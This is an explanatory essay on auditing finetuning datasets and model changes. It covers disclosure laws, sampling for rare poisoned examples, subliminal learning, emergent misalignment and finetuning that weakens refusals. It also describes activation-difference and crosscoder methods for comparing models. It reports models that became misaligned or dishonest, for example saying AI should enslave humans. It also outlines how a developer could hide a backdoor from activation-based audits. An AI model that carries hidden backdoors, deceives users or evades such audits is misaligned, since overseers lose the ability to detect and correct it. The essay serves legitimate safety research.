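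California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public in the state since the start of 2022. According to Popular AI, developers must post a "high-level summary" on their websites that covers 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected it and how they cleaned it, and whether any of it is synthetic.

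The law also applies to people who finetune other developers' models. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use is a developer under the law, and finetuning qualifies if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, warns that this could extend the law to a vast number of businesses that use leading models in their products. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models, so the customer-support company would probably have to post a summary if Californians can use its chatbot.

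Enforcement is less certain. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the state's attorney general would have to act under California's general unfair competition law. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI, finding the company's trade secret claims too general. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

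Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including finetuning. Providers use it to identify the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and any data from users or other models.

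However, the EU rule leaves out almost all downstream finetuners. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a finetuner would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. If the customer-support company finetuned the model on 5,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, three times over, it would use 7.5 million tokens, about one two-millionth of the original training.

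Even a complete and honest summary can't replace the examples for an auditor. The company could truthfully write that it used about 5,000 of its own support conversations from 2025, with personal information removed, but this wouldn't show how the answers are written. A summary of Tulu 3's data would probably not include the fact that some of the mathematics answers end with "I hope it is correct", since Tulu 3's developers had evidently not noticed the pattern. An auditor also can't score a summary's effect on the model, or remove part of the summary and retrain.

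California's disclosure requirement is vague partly on purpose. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, lawmakers replaced a stricter requirement to describe each dataset with one for a "high-level summary", because they accepted that too much detail might let competitors work out what data a company had used. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems together, so readers can't tell what went into the finetuning of any one model.

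### Sampling from a large dataset

Some developers publish all their finetuning data, but reading it could take one person years. The supervised finetuning data for Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has about 939,000 examples. A year later, the institute published more than 2 million for the instruction-following version of OLMo 3. Nvidia's first Nemotron post-training dataset, also released in 2025, has about 25.7 million, four-fifths of them on science and engineering. Someone who read one example a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years to read the Tulu data and over 200 to read Nvidia's.

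A random sample is quicker to read, and the chance that it misses a rare pattern is easy to calculate. Suppose that 250 examples in a dataset of 1,000,000 are responsible for a behaviour. Each example the reader draws has a 0.99975 chance of not being one of them, so the chance that a sample of n examples contains none is approximately

P(none) = 0.99975ⁿ

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05:

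n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99975 ≈ 11,980

The reader therefore has to go through about 12,000 examples, which takes five weeks of full-time work at one example a minute. Reading a sample of 1,000 would be an unusually careful inspection, but the sample has only a 22% chance of including any of the 250.

Readers also have to recognise a relevant example when they see it. If they notice only one in five, they have to read five times as many examples, or about 60,000. Often a single example looks unremarkable and only the repetition is suspicious. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five of the 250 relevant examples, someone would have to read about 37,000 examples and remember the earlier relevant ones when the later ones came up.

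This matters because research on data poisoning suggests that 250 examples in a million can be enough to change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included documents meant to plant a backdoor. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

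Most of these experiments concern initial training, and the main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. More complicated behaviours might need more poisoned examples and might weaken with later training. But in finetuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

If the number of harmful examples needed to affect a model stays roughly constant, the sample a reader must inspect to find one grows in proportion to the dataset. If 250 of the 25.7 million examples in Nvidia's dataset were harmful, a reader would need a sample of about 307,000 for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

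### Having a language model read everything

A developer today would more likely have a language model read the whole dataset, which a company can now afford. At the price per example that Xiao and Aranguri paid for toxicity ratings, a million examples would cost about $1,300 and Nvidia's dataset about $34,000, though long examples would cost more.

Errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a language model flags 90% of the 250 harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 225 harmful examples and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 45 would be correct. Flagging would still help, because someone would have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful example after reading 135 flagged ones, compared with 12,000 drawn at random from the full dataset.

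But the improvement depends on how well the language model can recognize harmful examples. If it flags only 5% of them, with the same rate of false alarms, the reader has to read about 2,400 flagged examples. If the harmful examples look completely ordinary, it flags them no more often than the others, and the reader is back to reading 12,000. Egler and colleagues' attack datasets were like this for ordinary content filters. Clustering and the other search tools can group examples before anyone judges them, which helps if the tool can represent the pattern.

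This difficulty remains even when the dataset is small. Ye and colleagues' datasets were small enough for a language model to read in full at almost no cost, but the frontier model they tested still often failed to pick the intended side effect.

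## When the dataset does not show what was learned

Someone can read every example in a finetuning dataset and still be wrong about what the model learned, because finetuning can have effects that readers usually assume it doesn't. In experiments, it has taught models things the text does not visibly contain, changed their behavior outside the text's subject, altered abilities the text never mentions, and failed to teach patterns the text shows. At least one of these results has also occurred in a commercial model.

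### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. One model, the teacher, receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short lists of numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains five numbers and asks for up to ten more, and the teacher's answer begins "654, 823, 571, 298". A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The remaining prompts and answers become the finetuning dataset for a student, a fresh copy of the same base model that never sees the instruction. After finetuning, the student often prefers owls too.

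*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher that preferred cats. Each model gave 2,000 answers to questions about its favourite animal. The base model chose the cat 3.1% of the time and the student 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose it 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model prefer cats.

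"Continuations of number sequences" describes this dataset completely and accurately. Reading more examples wouldn't show what the model learned, because each one means nothing to a reader beyond the numbers it contains.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models whose training had started from different random weights, as Tang, Anand and Paulo recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). This suggests that the numbers don't contain a code for "cat" that any model could learn, since such a code should work regardless of the student's base model.

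### The theorem about one gradient step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. The student then receives an input x, such as a list of numbers, and takes one small step towards the teacher's output on it.

For small changes in the weights, a model's output on x changes by J times the change, where the matrix J contains the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by about JΔ. To reduce the squared difference, gradient descent moves the student's weights by

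δ = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the step size. The dot product of the student's step with the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever x is about. If the change affected the teacher's output on x at all, the student moves at least partly in the same direction. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step that strengthened its preference for owls, the student's step can't weaken that preference and usually strengthens it.

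For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and training made the teacher prefer owls by raising its first weight by 1, so Δ = (1, 0). If J = (1, 2) for a list of numbers, the teacher's output on that list rises by 1. With η = 0.1, training the student to match that output changes its weights by (0.1, 0.2). The student's first weight also rises, even though the list has nothing to do with owls.

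The shared starting point matters because it gives both models the same J. A student with different weights might have J′ = (−1, 2) for the same list. Training it to raise its output would then change its weights by (−0.1, 0.2), which lowers the first weight. The first weight may have nothing to do with owls in that model anyway.

Li and colleagues tested this condition on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Using only random noise as input, they trained the student to reproduce some extra outputs of the teacher that play no part in classifying digits. A student that started from the same weights as the teacher then classified 75.16% of real digits correctly, while one that started from different weights classified 9.52% correctly, about the same as guessing.

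The theorem covers only the beginning of training. Zhang and Chen point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) that it doesn't guarantee the student keeps following the teacher over many steps, because J changes during training. In their small networks, students learned less from teachers that had moved very far from the shared starting point.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that has only been given an instruction still has the same weights as the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case. They found that the instruction acts largely like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that finetuning on the numbers teaches the student to add a similar vector.

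### Transfer between different models

Researchers now disagree about whether the two models need the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do, because the student must share the internal structures that turn a preference into particular numbers. It also cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers in the answers destroyed the effect.

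Tang and colleagues tested the question on two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in known ways. They trained many students with various settings and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows this share and, for those students only, the median rise in the animal's probability over a matched control:

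| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

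In all these conditions, far more students beat every control than chance would explain, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference to the size of the effect. Among the Pythia models with different weights and data order, the largest rise was 61.1 points, so strong transfer is possible but rare. These models are also small and had no chat training. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long finetuning that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer from Qwen to Llama, two families of larger chat models.

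Tang and colleagues also found that the preference can be transmitted partly through how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any connection between neighbouring numbers. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo. Someone who compared the Pythia data with numbers from an unbiased model might therefore notice odd frequencies, but they wouldn't learn from them which animal the teacher preferred.

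Researchers have produced similar effects with ordinary text, such as a teacher's answers to everyday instructions, filtered to remove every answer that mentions the teacher's preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that such answers often keep subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can identify. In these cases, the filter probably missed readable evidence. People can also hide harmful content in a dataset so that a reader sees nothing wrong.

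### Narrow data and broad changes

Even when a dataset's content is easy to see, finetuning on it can change the model in ways that go far beyond that content. Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. On eight questions unrelated to programming, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

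A careful reader of that dataset would notice the security holes and correctly predict that the model would write insecure code, but none of the examples mention enslaving anyone.

The forum post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* describes a control that changed the users' requests so that they explicitly ask for vulnerable code for educational purposes, such as teaching about security. Finetuning on these examples did not cause the broad misalignment, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. It seems to matter that the assistant harms a user who asked for something else.

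*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have found the effect across model families, sizes and finetuning methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter. The OLMo 3 model that Paulo and colleagues finetuned on bad career advice also shows it.

Developers have also caused broad changes by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked like ordinary training data, but it made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after release, and the discovery influenced how it trained the next version, Opus 4.8.

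#### Why the change spreads

A rank-1 adapter with A = (3, 4) shows how an update learned on one subject can affect others. For a programming prompt with activation (1, 1), the adapter adds 7 times B to the layer's output. If a question about money has activation (1, 0), the adapter adds 3 times B, so the output changes in the same direction by nearly half as much. The training data contains no questions about money, so training never corrects this change.

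Some evidence suggests that finetuned models behave this way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow finetuning. The activation changes on training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated test questions. However, this similarity doesn't explain why the shared change amounts to malice rather than, say, a preference for terse answers.

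A popular explanation is that the model adopts a different persona. Secretly sabotaging a user's code is typical of a malicious assistant, so training on such examples makes the model act like one and give bad answers to other questions too. This fits the control well, because an assistant that writes vulnerable code for a security class isn't malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects this explanation as anthropomorphic and argues that the misalignment depends on the particular dataset and that researchers can predict it from the base model's activations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the question as open.

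The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the misalignment rate changed substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. A single rate may also reflect both misalignment and a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. This was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length, which a reader looking for dangerous content would be unlikely to consider. Once the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

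### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Finetuning can weaken refusals even if the dataset contains no bad behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) showed this with standard instruction datasets and made it widely known. Later studies found the same in newer models and with other kinds of data, including the telecommunications data in *SafeCOMM*.

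Finetuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Asif and Amiri finetuned LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, and both models became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after finetuning on harmful examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take speech as input and found that the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That figure comes from finetuning on harmless recordings specially selected for the experiment, so an ordinary dataset would probably do less damage.

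Finetuning can also change behaviors other than refusal. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which finetuned models flattered users more or admitted less often that they didn't know something. It gives the example of a developer in the same position as the invented company, who finetunes a customer-support model on ordinary dialogues and wonders whether it now refuses less.

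To study such side effects, and to train adapters that describe them, Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 finetuned models from Hugging Face. Most earlier work had used models with deliberately implanted behaviours, but the tasks these 213 were trained on weren't necessarily related to safety. The researchers measured side effects without using the finetuning datasets, by running each finetuned model and its base model on 1,523 safety prompts. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the side effect in a category was the difference between the two models' average scores. If the customer-support company's base model scored 1.4 on cybercrime and its finetuned model 2.1, the shift would be 0.7.

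*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys the proposed explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I'm sorry, but", which would make refusals easy to disturb. Suppose the base model begins its answer to a request for a phishing email with a refusal 98% of the time and with a helpful opening 2% of the time. The refusal's logit is then higher than the helpful opening's by ln 49, or about 3.9. Every answer in the company's dataset begins helpfully, so finetuning may raise the logit of a helpful opening on other prompts too. If it rises by 2, the model would still refuse 87% of the time, but if it rises by 5, the model would refuse only 25% of the time.

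Other explanations in the survey are that safety training depends on a small part of the weights, that finetuning pulls the model back towards what it learned in pretraining, and that the damage depends on how similar the finetuning data is to the safety data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless finetuning disrupts the mechanism that leads from a harmful request to a refusal, and that this also explains why the lost safety can be recovered. The audio study supports this view, because its models still detected harmful requests internally after they stopped refusing them. These explanations could all be partly right. In each case, the damage depends on how the base model implements refusals, which the finetuning dataset doesn't describe.

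### Patterns that the model does not acquire

A reader can also predict a change that never happens. If the base model already follows a pattern, training on it has little effect, and it can even make the pattern rarer. Suppose that 60% of the answers in the customer-support dataset end with an offer of further help, but that the base model would have ended 90% of its answers to the same prompts in that way. Treating the ending as a single choice, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the offer's logit is

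p − q = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

where p is the model's probability of making the offer and q is the share of training answers that make it. The gradient is positive, so training lowers the logit. Someone who saw the offer in most of the examples would expect it to become more common, when in fact finetuning makes it less common.

In other cases, the data could teach a trait, but the model doesn't learn it because of how it was trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time after full finetuning, which can change all the weights, and 87% of the time after training with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. They tried several step sizes for each method and reported the one that transferred the preference most strongly, so a poor choice of step size for full finetuning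 doesn't explain the gap.

This is surprising, because developers often use LoRA to limit how much finetuning changes a model. Feng and colleagues found the same tendency with other restrictions. High-rank adapters that had barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples acquired it strongly once the training penalised large weights. More distinct examples also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small dataset more often did not. They tentatively suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. Restrictions can have the opposite effect on emergent misalignment. Feng and colleagues cite work in which penalising departures from the original model's outputs kept the misalignment narrow.

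Tang and colleagues observed subliminal learning in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights, so *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) went too far in concluding that the effect depends on LoRA altogether. An auditor who has only the dataset still can't tell whether the student model will like cats.

The base model also limits which traits a dataset can teach. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the model's activations never made the model prefer the animal, and neither did training on the teacher's numbers. The model showed no preference for peacocks after two passes over the data, but it did after ten.

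A test may also miss something a model has learned. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the preference weakened or disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in short stories and other everyday answers.

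### Reading the data through the base model

Many of these effects are easier to understand with access to the base model as well as the data. Across the 16 animals, the more strongly the teacher's vector changed Qwen's preferences, the more strongly the student tended to acquire them (a correlation of 0.75). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict detailed alignment scores after narrow finetuning from the activations that the test questions produced before finetuning. The trait projections that Kowal and colleagues used to select training examples also depend on the base model's activations.

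Such predictions have limits. When *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* paraphrased the test prompts or added random tokens to them, neither a general direction for misalignment nor a simple measure of distance predicted how the misalignment would change.

Ye and colleagues tested how much side effects depend on the base model. They first finetuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights to find datasets with surprising side effects, then finetuned five other Qwen and Llama models on each of those datasets. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five models. They conclude that side effects are largely a property of the data, which would make it reasonable to try to predict them from the data alone.

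But the effects that were hard to guess, which are the ones readers most need help with, were less dependable. Of the datasets whose effects language models had guessed correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those for which every guess was wrong. The share also varied by behaviour, from 85% for datasets that made a model respond as if it lived in the nineteenth century to 55% for those that affected its answers about drunk driving. Some datasets lost their effect even when Ye and colleagues finetuned the same model on them again.

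The dataset fully shows only which examples the developer used, and it may not show where they came from. For example, a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls looks like any other list of numbers. The dataset can help researchers choose what to test, but to find out how the behaviour changed, they have to run the finetuned model and compare it with the base model. The dataset is least informative about the internal mechanism, since the same examples can produce different weight changes depending on the base model and the training method.

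## Comparing activations before and after finetuning

Anyone who has both models can run them on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. At each layer and token, this gives an activation difference:

δ = h_ft − h_base

where h_ft is the finetuned model's activation and h_base is the base model's. If activations have 4,096 entries, so does δ, whereas the weight diff can have billions.

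Activation differences are also easier to describe than weight changes. Each difference is measured on a particular piece of text, so researchers can look for what the texts with large differences have in common. It already includes the combined effect of all the weight changes in earlier layers on that text, so researchers don't have to work out how those changes interact with each other or with the base model. Researchers can also apply the language model's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, to a difference and see which tokens score highest.

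The comparison covers only the texts someone chose to run the models on, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The chosen texts don't have to resemble the finetuning data, at least if that data is narrow enough. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL runs both models on 10,000 unrelated texts from a pretraining corpus and records the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens of each text. For each of these positions, it then averages the difference between the two models' activations over all the texts.

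Averaging removes whatever is particular to one text. Suppose three texts give the differences (4, 1), (2, 3) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 1). The first entry is positive every time, so it stays large, while the second changes sign and partly cancels out. Averaging over 10,000 texts leaves a shift that finetuning adds to the activations almost regardless of the input.

ADL has three ways of reading this average. The simplest, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the average. Suppose the unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0.5) for "cake" and (−0.5, 1) for "train". Without the normalisation, the average (3, 1) gives "cake" a score of 3.5 and "train" a score of −0.5.

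The logit lens assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means the same as it does at the end. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this need not be true, because the layers in between can rotate and mix the information. They replaced the logit lens with a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. This improved ADL's results on some backdoors but not others.

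The second way, Patchscope, uses the model itself to translate the average difference into words. The prompt lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a placeholder. A program replaces the placeholder's activation with a multiple of the average difference and records which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt repeats each word, the model tends to predict words that match the inserted vector. In Minder and colleagues' tests, Patchscope worked better than the logit lens.

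The third way is steering. While the finetuned model answers an ordinary prompt, a program adds a multiple of the average difference to its activations at every token. This exaggerates the shift that finetuning produced. ADL uses the largest multiple that still leaves the answers coherent.

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, and six had learned Taboo, a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences through subliminal learning.

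At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model and the kind of organism. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the model trained on number sequences, the top ten included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", which is more surprising because nobody could find cats by reading its data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee". This evidence comes from only one organism, because no other open model reliably showed such a preference.

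To measure how useful these results are, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. This agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the base and the finetuned model. A black-box agent had the same task but received ordinary answers from the models instead of the ADL results. Another language model, which knew the truth, graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5:

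| Information | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 means the agent found the broad objective. For a model with false beliefs about baking, naming the topic was enough for a 2, while a higher grade required specific false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. ADL is therefore very good at identifying the subject but much less reliable on the details. According to the paper's abstract, the agent was over 30 times better than the baselines on details, but a few more baseline successes would greatly reduce that figure, because the baseline rate was only 1%.

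ADL's advantage also depended on the model organism. The black-box agents did very well on the Taboo models, because those models openly talked about the game. The ADL results alone reliably revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

An auditor may not have the exact model that the finetuning started from. If a developer finetuned a chat model and only its base model is public, the difference in activations also includes everything the chat training changed. Minder and colleagues tested this case with five sets of false facts in two chat models, and the agent's grades were not significantly worse. The effects of the short, narrow finetuning were still clearly detectable despite the much broader chat training before it.

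### Why narrow finetuning leaves such clear traces

A model finetuned on documents about cakes shifts its activations towards cakes even when it processes an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes this. If every training document is about cakes, a constant shift towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them, and the training data has no documents on other subjects, where the same shift would raise the loss.

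They tested this by removing the push. At every token, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along the average difference d with the same part of the base model's activation:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = d dᵀ / |d|²

For example, suppose d points along the first coordinate, the base activation is (1, 2), and the finetuned activation is (4, 3). The new activation is (1, 3), which undoes the change along the first coordinate and keeps the change along the second.

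If the overfitting explanation is right, this should make the model worse at predicting the finetuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. All three small models tested got worse at predicting the finetuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models also got better at predicting ordinary text, but Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse. Replacing unrelated directions also did some damage in Gemma, probably because finetuning had changed its activations more generally. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for the Qwen and Llama models but incomplete for Gemma.

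Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with different amounts of unrelated pretraining text. Adding just 4,000 of these texts made the traces much weaker. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The extra data also made the false facts harder for a small Llama model to learn, but this effect was considerably smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore learn much of what its finetuning data teaches without leaving a trace that researchers can read with ADL.

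Other work found mixing less effective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines in military contexts, with up to seven recipes, and concluded that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on its training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined these models and found that adding chat data only partly removed the traces from synthetic documents. In the models with false beliefs about cakes, the activation differences still translated into words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient". Minder and colleagues' results may have been clearer partly because they mixed in pretraining text, the same kind of text on which they then looked for traces.

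The more important limit is that comparing activations reveals less about broad finetuning. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training in the activation differences, and only partial traces of finetuning for a particular domain. They warn that model organisms may make commercial finetuning seem easier to interpret than it is.

A developer can also hide a backdoor from ADL by penalising the model during training for differing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this pushes the words that would reveal the backdoor far down ADL's lists, although methods that compare weights can still find them.

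For the customer-support company, ADL might well produce words such as "refund" and "delivery", from which an outside auditor could learn something but the company would learn nothing new. ADL would reveal the weaker refusals only if they came with a shift in activations on ordinary text.

### Crosscoders

Averaging over texts hides changes that occur in only a few of them. If finetuning alters the activations only when a user asks for something dangerous, the effect on the average of 10,000 web pages will be tiny. Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning individual features, which may each be active in only a small share of the texts.

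A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. At each token it takes the activations of both models and computes a single set of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs both activations from the same strengths, but with a separate direction for each model:

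ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_ft = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,ft + b_ft

Here dⱼ,base and dⱼ,ft are the two directions of feature j, and b_base and b_ft are constants. Training minimises the loss

L = |h_base − ĥ_base|² + |h_ft − ĥ_ft|² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (|dⱼ,base| + |dⱼ,ft|)

The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The last, known as an L1 penalty, discourages using many features, and λ sets how strongly.

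To judge whether a feature belongs to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

R = ½ [1 + (|d_ft| − |d_base|) / max(|d_ft|, |d_base|)]

If the lengths are equal, R is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the base direction has length zero, R is 1 and the feature seems to exist only in the finetuned model. A feature that exists only in the base model has an R of 0.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' scores formed three clear groups. Nearly all the features were shared, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 of its own. Almost all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. They suspect that the finetuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

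Most of the features that belonged to only one model had no obvious interpretation, so they don't give a clear list of what finetuning added and removed. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that such features tend to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things.

### False differences and how to correct them

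Some of these features only appear to be specific to one model, because the L1 penalty can create differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), by partly the same team as the ADL paper and six months earlier, describes two ways this happens.

The first is that the penalty can shrink a direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes an amount s to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reproduces an amount c of it. For that model, the loss is

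(s − c)² + λc

This is smallest at c = s − λ/2, or at c = 0 if s is less than λ/2. If λ = 1 and a feature contributes 1 in the finetuned model and 0.5 in the base model, the crosscoder reproduces 0.5 in the finetuned model and nothing in the base model. R is then 1, while the true score is 0.75. The feature appears to be new, although the base model has it at half the strength.

Second, the crosscoder can split one shared feature in two. A shared feature whose directions both have length 1 adds λf(1 + 1) = 2λf to the loss. Two separate features, one for each model, add λf + λf, which is the same amount. A concept that both models have can therefore end up as one feature that seems to exist only in the base model and another that seems to exist only in the finetuned one. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

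To detect such errors, they calculate how much of a supposedly new feature best explains the base model's activations, and divide this by the amount that best explains the finetuned model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the finetuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example with shrinkage, the ratio would be 0.5. Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error shows which of the two problems occurred.

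In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the others to zero. This rule doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak directions to shrink. It also discourages splitting, because two features use up two of the limited number that can be active. Most of the apparently new features in the resulting crosscoder were genuine.

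They also checked whether the features affect behaviour. They added a set of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, they split the 3,176 features with the highest R into two halves by score. The higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the higher-scoring half did about as well as the other half or worse, so R did not help identify the features that affect behaviour most in that crosscoder.

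Many of the BatchTopK features are easy to interpret. Some respond to different kinds of requests that the model refuses, and another responds when the user states something false. One feature had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it apparently detects questions about the model's own experiences. Forty percent of the chat-specific features were active mostly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers, which suggests that much of the change from chat training happens at those markers.

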